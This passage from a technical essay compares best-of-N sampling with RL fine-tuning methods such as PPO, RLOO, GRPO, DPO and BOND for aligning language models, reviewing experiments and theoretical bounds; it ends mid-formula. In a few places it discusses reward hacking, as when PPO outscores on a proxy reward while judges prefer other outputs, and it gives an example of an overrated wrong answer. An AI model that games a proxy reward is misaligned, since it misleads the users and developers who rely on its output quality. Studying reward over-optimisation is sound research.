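The team chose the formulas empirically, after trying several alternatives. The RL formula cannot be right very close to the base model, where its slope becomes infinite. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, so over-optimisation did less damage, while $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ stayed nearly the same at every proxy size.

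The experiment therefore supports the claim in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* that RL "lags behind the naive BoN search in terms of performance" only if performance means the gold score at a given KL, and only while the model stays fairly close to the base model. At equal proxy scores, RL at first had lower gold scores than best-of-N but later overtook it. The human preferences in WebGPT would have supported the claim better.

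Gao and colleagues also warn that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". Some changes to a model raise the KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. A method that makes many inconsequential changes will look inefficient when plotted against KL, even if its answers are just as good.

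RL's higher peak also has caveats. The gold model's judgments are consistent, unlike those of human raters, and its errors may resemble the proxy's because both are GPT-3 reward models. The team used default values for most PPO settings and no KL penalty in the main runs. Adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, as theory predicts for a penalised objective, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL. The penalty's effect on gold scores was much like that of stopping training early, though the team cautions that this result could depend on the training settings.

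### Summaries and dialogue judged by GPT-4

The experiments in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* pit the group's own method, which steers a frozen model's choice of tokens, against both PPO and best-of-128. The first task was to write one-sentence summaries. The group fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on a dataset of 96,000 summaries with human quality labels and trained reward models for three qualities: whether the source supports everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captures the main ideas, and whether it is concise. GPT-4 then judged pairs of summaries. Its preference for the group's method was as follows:

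| Quality | Against the base model | Against PPO | Against best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 73.1% | 64.8% | 49.7% |
| Main ideas | 77.0% | 59.3% | 48.3% |
| Conciseness | 74.9% | 56.2% | 49.2% |
| Average | 75.0% | 60.1% | 49.1% |

These figures compare PPO with best-of-128 only indirectly, through a third method. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply that best-of-128 would beat PPO in about 61% of comparisons, almost the same as the estimate from WebGPT. But the formula assumes that each method has the same strength against every opponent. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, GPT-4 preferred the group's method to PPO for some feature that best-of-128 lacks.

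The way the group chose its PPO model may also have put PPO at a disadvantage. They trained with three strengths of KL penalty and kept the model with the highest reward-model score at any point in training, which can select a model that has already passed its peak in real quality. On conciseness, PPO earned a higher reward than the group's method, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from the group's method. The group calls this reward hacking. An earlier version of the same PPO model might have written better summaries. The group also chose the settings for its own method by highest reward, but that method scored well with GPT-4 too.

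The group added a tree search at inference to the PPO model, which explores several continuations of a partly written answer. This helped PPO slightly, reducing GPT-4's preference for the group's method from 60.1% to 57.0%. The search used as much computation per answer as the group's method, so greater inference compute explains at most a small part of that method's lead over plain PPO.

For dialogue, the group used Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which has about 161,000 conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. With GPT-4 as the judge, the group's method beat DPO in 55% of comparisons and was about level with best-of-128, or slightly ahead. PPO did poorly. The group tried three well-known implementations and more than 20 combinations of settings, but training was unstable, and the group reported the best run.

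This shows that PPO can be hard to use, a drawback when choosing a method. Best-of-N has no training run that can fail in this way. But a failed run tells us little about how good a successful one would be, so the dialogue result is weak evidence that RL produces worse answers.

### AlpacaFarm's human evaluation

Dubois and colleagues at Stanford built AlpacaFarm to make research on human feedback cheaper by simulating the raters. To check the simulation, they also trained and evaluated models with real people. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions, had 16 crowdworkers compare pairs of its answers, and trained a reward model on those judgements. For 805 new instructions, the crowdworkers then compared each method's answers with those from Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

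| Method | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% |
| Best-of-N | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% |
| Base model | 44.3% |

PPO's win rate was 4.4 percentage points higher than best-of-N's, even though PPO generates only one answer per question. With 805 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The difference is about 1.8 times its own standard error, a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

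The value of $N$ is also unclear. The main results list the 50.7% under best-of-1024, but a later table gives 51% for best-of-16. The human win rates rose and then fell as $N$ increased, so 1,024 samples could well have done worse than 16.

Length may explain some of PPO's lead. The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and PPO's answers averaged 637 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 and 278 for the base model. That preference helped both methods against the base model, and probably helped PPO a little more.

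In this experiment, expert iteration meant fine-tuning the base model once on the answers that best-of-N had selected. Its win rate was five points below best-of-N's, so imitating the selected answers was not enough to reproduce the best-of-N distribution.

AlpacaFarm also gives a reason to be cautious about using GPT-4 as a judge. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* cites AlpacaFarm as evidence that GPT-4's judgements agree well with people's. On individual comparisons, a basic GPT-4 prompt matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and another human rater matched it 66% of the time. But when Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt both to supply the training comparisons and to judge the results, best-of-1024 did much better than PPO, which contradicts the crowdworkers' ranking.

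The team's favoured explanation is that GPT-4 is too consistent. Human judgements differed from the majority of other human judgements about 35% of the time, while repeated GPT-4 judgements differed from their own majority about 10% of the time. A reward model can learn such consistent preferences more accurately, so optimising harder against it kept improving the results, without the decline seen with human feedback. To imitate people better, the team switched to 13 simulated raters with different prompts and models, and added random errors to the training comparisons. PPO then won 46.8% of comparisons against Davinci003 and best-of-1024 won 45.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

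The reversal shows that a judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still be part of a set-up in which the two methods rank in the opposite order. It does not apply directly to the summarisation experiment, where people supplied the training data and GPT-4 only judged the outputs.

### PPO with better tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, also started from Llama 2 7B but got much better results with PPO on the dialogue data where it had proved unstable. GPT-4 preferred their PPO model's answers to the base model's in 58% of comparisons, judged 29% to be ties and preferred the base model's in 13%. Against DPO, PPO won 42%, tied 28% and lost 30%. Against a version of DPO that repeatedly generated new answers and had a reward model label them, PPO won 36%, tied 36% and lost 28%.

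Three changes improved the PPO training: rescaling the advantages within each batch, using larger batches, and slowly moving the reference model toward the model being trained. The last change loosens the usual constraint on the trained model, because the KL penalty no longer measures how far that model is from the original base model.

On the dialogue data, though, these refinements made little difference. An independent reward model gave average scores of 0.532 to the base model, 0.611 to DPO, 0.706 to ordinary PPO with small batches and no refinements, and 0.718 to PPO with all of them. The refinements mattered far more for programming tasks, but their absence probably wasn't what destabilised PPO in the earlier dialogue experiment. The two teams used different code and reward models, and either could be responsible.

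Xu and colleagues did not include best-of-N in their dialogue experiments, but both studies tested against DPO, so their results can be compared indirectly. Their PPO model beat DPO 56% of the time, counting ties as half a win. In the earlier experiment, which also used Llama 2 7B, the HH data and GPT-4 as judge, a method that performed about as well as best-of-128 beat DPO 55% of the time. This suggests that a successful PPO run and best-of-128 would perform similarly on this dataset. The comparison is rough because the DPO models came from separate training runs and the teams may have counted ties differently.

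The same study gives a reason not to treat DPO as a stand-in for RL when judging best-of-N. Suppose a base model gives each of two answers 50% of the time and never gives a third, and the only recorded comparison prefers the first answer to the second. If the trained model gives the first answer with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, though nobody has judged the third answer. A model that exactly optimized the RL objective would never give the third answer.

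Real models rarely assign exactly zero probability, but DPO had a related problem in practice. Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on a safety dataset, using Llama 2 7B, and found that 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's. PPO's answers also scored higher for helpfulness on the dataset's own evaluation model. DPO improved when they first fine-tuned the base model on safe answers from that dataset, so that its outputs looked more like the recorded comparisons. A best-of-N win over DPO may therefore reflect a mismatch between DPO's training data and its base model, and it does not show that PPO would also lose.

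### Results by study

The preference experiments compared PPO and best-of-N each with the same baseline, so the better method is the one that did better against that baseline.

| Study | Base model | N | Judge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 64 | Human contractors | Best-of-N |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 family, mainly 1.2 billion parameters | Up to 60,000 | Gold reward model | Best-of-N at low equal KL; PPO for peak quality |
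| Dubois and colleagues, human feedback | LLaMA 7B | 1,024 or 16 | Crowdworkers | PPO, narrowly |
| Dubois and colleagues, 13 simulated raters | LLaMA 7B | 1,024 | Simulated raters | No clear winner |
| Dubois and colleagues, one GPT-4 prompt | LLaMA 7B | 1,024 | GPT-4 | Best-of-N |
| *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, summaries | LLaMA 7B | 128 | GPT-4 | Best-of-N |
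| *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, dialogue | Llama 2 7B | 128 | GPT-4 | Best-of-N, with unstable PPO training |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Llama 2 7B | Not tested | GPT-4 | PPO over DPO |

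## Why trained models fall short of best-of-N

In WebGPT and in the summarisation experiment, best-of-N would have beaten PPO in an estimated 61% of comparisons. In theory, the gap should be smaller. At equal KL, the exact optimum of the RL objective has at least as high an average reward as best-of-N, and its win rate is usually only a few points lower. Possible causes include the value function that PPO trains alongside the model, the use of one set of weights for every prompt, a loss of diversity, and best-of-N's greater use of compute. Another is that RL training depends on the size of reward gaps, while best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers.

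### Training the model and its value function together

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* traces this shortfall to PPO's value function. The value function has to predict how well the current model will finish an answer, but the model changes with every update, so the correct prediction keeps changing. Errors in these predictions make the model's updates noisy. Training also has to keep the model close to the base model, and algorithms that train a policy and a value function together handle such constraints badly. The researchers conjecture that these difficulties lead PPO to settle on poor solutions.

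If this is right, results should improve when the value function becomes more accurate or when training relies on it less. Algorithms without a value function should also close the gap with best-of-N.

The group's results show that the value function's accuracy matters. Their method trains a value function for the frozen base model and uses it to choose tokens. When they increased the training data from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the value function's mean squared error fell from 0.85 to 0.68 and the average reward rose from 0.29 to 0.41. But unlike PPO, the method also leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses the value function to choose every token, so its win over PPO doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

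*Back to Basics* tests this more directly by varying λ, which controls how heavily PPO relies on the value function. At λ = 0, PPO credits each token with the change in predicted reward after the model writes it. At λ = 1, PPO credits the token with the finished answer's actual reward minus the reward predicted before the token was written. This is noisier, because everything the model writes later affects the result, but errors in the predictions no longer bias the update. With Llama 7B and the HH dialogue data, the reward rose steadily as λ increased from 0 to 1, so PPO did best when it relied least on the value function.

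The paper's explanation is that a language model is already good before RL begins. It concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so updates are less noisy than in RL tasks where a model starts from scratch, and a value function is less necessary to smooth them. The same experiments cast some doubt on the moving-target part of the hypothesis. PPO's limit on large updates took effect less than 5% of the time, which suggests the model was changing slowly.

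The paper also compared algorithms that use a value function to different degrees. GPT-4 judged their answers against human-written summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) or the preferred replies in HH:

| Algorithm | Role of the value function | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Estimates reward partway through an answer | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
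| REINFORCE | None | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | None | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Most of REINFORCE's improvement over PPO came from no longer using the value function's estimates partway through an answer. Removing the value function altogether added at most three more points, and RLOO's four answers per prompt added another six to nine. The 20-point gap between PPO and the vanilla policy gradient on Llama 7B probably overstates the harm from those estimates, because that PPO model had learned to give very short replies, averaging 16.5 tokens compared with 60.6 for RLOO. Xu and colleagues got much better results from PPO on the same dialogue data.

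These results should largely carry over to GRPO. In a group of $k$ answers, let $r_i$ be the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ the mean reward of the whole group, and $\bar r_{-i}$ the mean reward of the other answers. A line of algebra shows how GRPO's baseline relates to RLOO's:

$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i + (k-1)\,\bar r_{-i}}{k} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big)$$

GRPO's advantages, before it divides them by the standard deviation, are a constant multiple of RLOO's, and a different learning rate would offset that constant. In the example about the sky, answer D's advantage is 1.6 under RLOO and three quarters of that, 1.2, under GRPO before the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, tells readers to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

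*Back to Basics* did not compare RLOO with best-of-N, so it doesn't show whether removing the value function closes the gap. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence in *BOND* that it does not. They trained Google's Gemma 7B using REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and two answers per prompt, at four strengths of KL penalty. They also trained it with J-BOND, their own method for imitating best-of-N. J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between average reward and KL than any of the four REINFORCE runs.

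No policy can have a higher average reward than the exact RL optimum at the same KL. So if J-BOND scored higher than REINFORCE at the same KL, REINFORCE had not reached its optimum, even though it had no value function. REINFORCE might have done better with more than two answers per prompt. Still, training the policy and value function together can only be part of the explanation.

### One set of weights for every prompt

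Best-of-N searches separately for a good answer to each prompt, whereas a trained model has to store what it learned about all prompts in one set of weights. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the work of inference during training instead of for every input. This saves computation, but an update that improves the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another.

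In an extreme case, half of all prompts call for a long answer and half for a short one. The right length earns a reward of 1 and the wrong length −1. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart has an average reward of 0, however it mixes long and short answers. If it gives each length half the time, best-of-4 finds the right one for 94% of prompts, for an average reward of 0.875. Real models can tell these prompts apart, but they may miss subtler differences that the reward model detects.

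Trained models' shortfall against best-of-N does not seem to come from trouble applying what they learned to new prompts. If it did, the gap should be wider on unfamiliar material. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise Reddit posts about relationships, then tested them on posts about relationships and on posts from other forums. They mostly found no significant difference between the two sets, either for best-of-N or for the trained models. Best-of-N had the highest win rates on both.

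So poor generalisation was probably not the main problem there, although posts from different Reddit forums still have much in common. The weights might still lack the capacity to represent the best answers, even for familiar prompts. To test that, researchers have to train a model to reproduce best-of-N's output.

### Loss of diversity

Researchers often find that RLHF narrows the range of answers a model gives. *Back to Basics* cites work by Kirk and colleagues on this narrowing and treats it as part of the "alignment tax", the abilities a model loses in exchange for a higher reward.

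The RL objective does little to prevent narrowing. Multiplying the earlier equation for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ by $\beta$ shows that a model $\pi$ scores exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ below the objective's maximum. Suppose there are two equally good ways to explain why the sky is blue, and the ideal model would use each half the time. A model that always uses the first has a KL of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the ideal. With $\beta = 0.05$, dropping the second explanation lowers the objective by only about 0.03 reward units.

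But a user who asks the question once still gets an equally good explanation. Best-of-N also narrows the range of answers, because it discards the low-scoring ones. If the rewards of the base model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact RL optimum keeps that spread, while best-of-4 reduces it to about $0.7\sigma$. Answers can therefore have a narrow range of rewards and still be good.

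Amini and colleagues' results also suggest that narrowing was not the reason their trained models fell short. They varied the sampling temperature, a setting that, when lowered, makes a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly. For every method, the average reward was higher at lower temperatures, where the models sampled more narrowly.

Narrowing the spread of a model's scores makes it less useful to sample the model several times. Under the same normal distribution, the best of four answers scores $1.03\sigma$ above the average. If training halves the spread, drawing four answers from the trained model adds only about $0.51\sigma$. This could be one reason best-of-N on the PPO model in WebGPT did little better than best-of-N on the base model.

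The differences in diversity that *Back to Basics* reports between algorithms may reflect answer length more than variety. The paper measures diversity partly by the share of two-word sequences in an answer that are distinct, which tends to be higher in short answers because they have less room for repetition. On the HH data, PPO scored highest (0.60) and wrote the shortest answers, while DPO scored lowest (0.39) and wrote the longest. Across all eight training set-ups, no set-up with longer average answers scored higher than one with shorter answers.

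### The extra computation

Best-of-128 generates 128 answers to every question, while a trained model generates one, so the extra computation could explain why best-of-128 does better. If computation were the main cause, a trained model should catch up when it can use more of it, and methods that use less computation than best-of-128 should do worse.

The evidence fits neither prediction well. Adding a tree search to the PPO model in the summarisation experiment improved its results only slightly. The group's own method came close to best-of-128 with what they estimated was at most a sixth of the computation, so reaching that quality evidently does not require sampling 128 complete answers.

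Best-of-N uses extra computation to find good answers without training, but this doesn't explain why a model could not learn to give those answers directly. Best-of-N only makes some of the base model's answers more likely and others less likely, so a model with the same probabilities would do equally well with one answer per question.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts a limit on the loss from using one answer. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1. If the base model supplies the training answers and training uses groups of $m$ answers, with $m$ larger than $K$, then

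$$\text{reward of best-of-}K - \text{reward of one trained answer} \;\le\; \beta \log m + C\,L_m$$

Here $L_m$ is the training loss, and no answer may become more than $C$ times as probable as under the base model. For best-of-16 with $\beta = 0.01$ and $m = 17$, the first term is only 0.028. The rest depends on how small training can make the loss. $C$ magnifies any remaining loss, and it has to be about 16 for the model to reproduce best-of-16, because best-of-16 makes the best answers up to 16 times as likely.

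### Sensitivity to the size of reward gaps

Best-of-N only requires the reward model to rank the answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. In RLHF, however, the same reward model can produce worse results than a less accurate one.

The answers about the sky show how this can happen. If all four rewards are divided by ten, A, B, C and D score −0.04, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.19. Best-of-4 still returns D 68% of the time. Under RLOO, though, D's advantage falls from 1.6 to 0.16, so each update changes the model far less. With $\beta = 1$, the exact RL optimum also gives D less often, 28% of the time instead of 58%. A reward model that ranked A and B in the wrong order but scored D far above the rest would train the model better despite being less accurate.

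A developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$, but the same $\beta$ applies to all prompts, and rewards may vary widely for one prompt and hardly at all for another. GRPO partly addresses this by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which gives prompts with small and large reward gaps a similar influence on the update. Training still depends on more than rank, because the relative sizes of the gaps within a group matter.

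### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

Training a model to give best-of-N's answers in a single attempt, known as distillation, tests several of these explanations at once. If it succeeds, the model's weights can represent those answers, so the problem must be the usual objective or how training optimizes it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the distillation method could be at fault.

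The simplest approach is to collect best-of-N's answers and fine-tune the model to imitate them. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, this would reproduce best-of-N exactly, but Gui and colleagues got only marginal improvements over the base model, and Amini and colleagues also failed to balance reward and KL well. *Back to Basics* tested a related method, RAFT, which repeatedly imitates the best of several answers from the current model. RLOO with two answers per prompt roughly matched or beat RAFT with four. RLOO also learns from the losing answers, which imitation discards. The poor results of imitation therefore do not show that the model's weights lack the capacity to match best-of-N.

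More successful methods rely on best-of-N being the exact RL optimum when the reward is $\log u$ and the KL penalty is $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, where $u$ is an answer's quantile among the base model's answers. A developer can therefore train a model toward best-of-N by replacing each reward with $\log u$.

This new reward penalises bad answers much more than it favours excellent ones. It rises by 3.9 between the bottom 1% and the median, but by only 0.7 between the median and the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this asymmetry and the reward's dependence on rank alone make reward hacking less likely.

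**BOND.** Sessa and colleagues estimate each answer's quantile by sampling several answers to the same prompt from the base model (16 in their first experiments) and counting how many score no higher. Training then combines two kinds of update:

1. The base model writes N answers, and the model being trained learns to imitate the best one. This encourages it to cover the whole range of answers that best-of-N gives.
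2. The model being trained writes its own answers, and a policy-gradient update rewards those with high quantiles and penalises movement away from the base model. This encourages it to avoid answers that best-of-N would rarely give.

In a summarisation experiment, giving both updates equal weight brought the model close to best-of-N by both measures of divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi)$. Imitation alone raised the quantiles of the model's answers more slowly.

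This takes a lot of compute when N is large, so the team also trained in stages. Taking the best of two answers from a model that already reproduces best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, and seven rounds of best-of-2 training would reach best-of-128. J-BOND, the practical version, replaces separate rounds with a reference model that gradually follows the model being trained. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the current model and two from the reference. The current model's answer gets a reward of $-\log 16 \approx -2.77$ if it scores below both reference answers, and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is exactly $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$.

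Google used J-BOND to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1, which shows that the method works at a practical scale. However, judges in the main experiments did not compare J-BOND's answers with those of best-of-N.

**Variational best-of-N.** Amini and colleagues use only the second kind of update and carry it out with PPO. They estimate the quantiles before training, so N becomes a setting in the objective, and raising it requires no additional samples. In one experiment with N = 10, 32 samples per prompt gave results competitive with larger sample counts, and the whole process took about ten minutes on one processor.

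This method and ordinary RLHF both use PPO, so comparing them shows how much the objective matters. The team trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, varying the strength of each method. They then identified the models on the Pareto front, which are those that no other trained model beat on one measure without doing worse on the other.

| Training method | Share of front, win rate and KL | Share of front, average reward and KL |
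|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| PPO with the usual objective | 4% | 33% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares depend partly on how many settings the team tried for each method. Best-of-N did better than all of the trained models. The Reddit experiment used N = 100, and a larger reward model that had played no part in training scored the summaries. Variational best-of-N clearly beat ordinary PPO at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at higher ones. Best-of-N again came first at every temperature.

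Both versions of PPO trained a value function, so joint training cannot explain the difference between them, but the change in the reward can. Amini and colleagues note that RL algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards, and using quantiles removes that scale.

**BoNBoN.** Gui and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning. The base model writes N answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks out the best and the worst. One part of the loss teaches the model to imitate the best answer. The other adjusts the relative probability of the two. On average, best-of-N raises the logarithm of the ratio between the best answer's probability and the worst's by

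$$(N-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

For N = 4, this value is 5.5, which corresponds to a ratio about 245 times as large. The loss pushes the model toward that exact value, so the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty strength. Both parts are necessary. Without imitation, the model can reach the right ratio by making both answers less likely, and in practice it tended to shift the lost probability to very long answers.

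On the HH data, a single answer from a BoNBoN model trained with N = 8 beat the base model's answer about 85% of the time, as scored by the reward model used to rank its training answers. Exact best-of-8 sampling should win 88.9% of such comparisons. Amini and colleagues got much weaker results with BoNBoN in both of their experiments, especially at high sampling temperatures, so its success may depend on the task and training details.

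None of these methods has fully matched best-of-N, but they have come close enough to show that limited model capacity cannot explain most of the gap. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the direct comparisons with best-of-N used an N of about 100 or less. Imitating best-of-10,000 could be much harder, because the model would have to learn to produce answers it had seen very rarely.

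### Training for best-of-N afterwards

Developers can combine training with best-of-N sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that techniques related to best-of-N often run in "Pro" tiers of chat models, which spend extra computation on each question. A developer who plans to use best-of-N should train the model for it, because the model that gives the best single answer may not give the best set of answers to choose from.

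Suppose a cautious model always earns a reward of 1, while a bold one earns 2 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. With one attempt, the cautious model does better, averaging 1 compared with 0.6. With best-of-4, the bold model succeeds at least once 76% of the time and averages 1.52, while the cautious model still gets 1. Ordinary RL favours the cautious behaviour even if the product always uses best-of-4.

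Inference-aware fine-tuning changes the objective to the expected reward of the best answer in a group. The gradient of that objective gives each answer credit for how much it raised the group's maximum:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j r_j\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \Big(\max_j r_j - \max_{j \neq i} r_j\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

For the four answers about the sky, D gets 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8, since the best reward without it would have been C's 1.1. The other three get nothing. GRPO would also encourage C, because C's reward is above the group's average. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes the rule that gives D 0.8, and a variant of it, as changes to GRPO's advantages. Both come from Chow and colleagues. The variant also credits only the best answer but subtracts the group's average reward, so D gets 1.2.

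Another approach, InfAlign, keeps ordinary KL-penalised RL but changes the reward. It converts each answer's score to its quantile among the base model's scores, then transforms the quantile to suit the procedure used after training, such as best-of-N. Both approaches can preserve variety that ordinary RL would remove, because a way of answering that usually fails but occasionally scores very high is useful when the user sees only the best attempt.

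### The best-supported explanation

Trained models seem to fall short of best-of-N mainly because of the training process. RL algorithms often fail to reach the optimum of their objective, and J-BOND's lead over REINFORCE supports this explanation. Relying on raw reward scores makes that optimum harder to reach, which is supported by the results of variational best-of-N, which changed the reward but kept PPO. PPO's value function widens the gap when training relies heavily on its predictions, but replacing PPO with RLOO or GRPO probably would not eliminate the gap.

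A direct test would be to train models with RLOO and GRPO, using raw rewards in some runs and reward quantiles in others, then have people compare their answers with best-of-N answers from the same base and reward models. If the models trained on quantiles matched best-of-N, limited capacity would explain little of the gap between trained models and best-of-N.

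## When best-of-N is the worse choice

Best-of-N returns whichever answer scores highest, so it does badly when the reward model gives its highest scores to wrong answers. Larger values of $N$ make this more likely, because they produce more of the rare answers that seldom appeared in the reward model's training data. Even with an accurate reward model, best-of-N can be the worse choice if the service answers so many questions that training would be cheaper, or if the base model almost never produces the answer the user needs.

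### A rare answer that the reward model overrates

Suppose the base model can also give a fifth answer, E, to the question about why the sky is blue. E is a polished essay claiming that the sky reflects the sea, and it appears once in 1,000 attempts. The reward model scores it 3.0, but its true quality is −3. The other four answers share the remaining probability equally, and their scores are accurate. Best-of-N returns E whenever at least one of the $N$ draws is E, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^N$.

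| N | Chance of returning E | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.91 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.60 | −1.20 |

As $N$ grows, the average reward-model score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at about 1.82 near $N = 13$ and then falls. Beyond about 280 samples, best-of-N does worse than a single answer from the base model. An ordinary test of the reward model would probably not reveal the problem, because the model misranks only 0.2% of random pairs of base-model answers.

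Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with their gold reward model. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N got worse once $N$ passed 16 in AlpacaFarm, where 25% of the simulated preference labels were wrong.

With a poor enough reward model, best-of-N can be worse than picking an answer at random. Ichihara and colleagues drew 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used a stronger reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, as the judge. On prompts that test harmlessness, one of the weaker reward models produced rankings that barely correlated with the judge's (a rank correlation of 0.09), and a random answer beat its best-of-128 choice 52.7% of the time. With a reward model whose correlation with the judge was 0.60, a random answer won only 7.1% of the time.

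### The case that best-of-N is suboptimal

A developer could limit the damage by choosing $N$ carefully. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that even the ideal $N$ can leave best-of-N well short of what other methods achieve with the same samples and scores. They measure the reward model's error by the average squared gap between its score $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$, over answers from the base model:

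$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

In the example, only E has an error, so $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001 \times 6^2 = 0.036$. They measure success by average true reward and compare best-of-N with a better policy $\pi^*$. The difficulty of matching that policy depends on its coverage $C$, which is the average of $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the better policy's own answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most of the order of

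$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term covers the risk that none of the $N$ draws is as good as an answer from $\pi^*$. The second covers the risk of choosing an overrated answer. Best-of-N makes any answer at most $N$ times as likely as the base model does, so the average squared error over the answers it returns is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most the square root of that.

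Raising $N$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. They balance at $N \approx (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, which leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for a given $C$. The best possible guarantee for any method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, then $\varepsilon^{2/3} = 0.01$, ten times as large. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-N loses this much whatever the value of $N$. They trace the loss to $N$ controlling both how widely best-of-N searches and how far it can stray from typical answers.

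Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It replaces the KL penalty in the usual RL objective with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. The ideal policy then becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws $N$ answers and works out $\lambda$ from their scores. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

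An answer's weight rises linearly with its score under the chi-squared method, but exponentially under the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.2$ and many draws, the chi-squared method returns D about 99% of the time and E about 0.9% of the time, for an average quality of 1.85. Under the KL penalty, no choice of $\beta$ gets the average quality above about 1.57, because settings strong enough to favour D over C favour E even more. The exact RL optimum therefore does worse here than a well-tuned best-of-N, so the danger of overrated answers alone is not a reason to prefer RL fine-tuning.

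### The case that best-of-N is optimal

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable conclusion by changing both measures. Their measure of reward-model error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, is the share of random pairs of base-model answers on which the reward model and the true reward disagree, with a half penalty if only one of them has a tie. It is about 0.002 in the example. They measure success by win rate against the base model. Ignoring constants and logarithms again, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most

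$$N \varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \sum_y \max\big(0,\; \pi^*(y \mid x) - N \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

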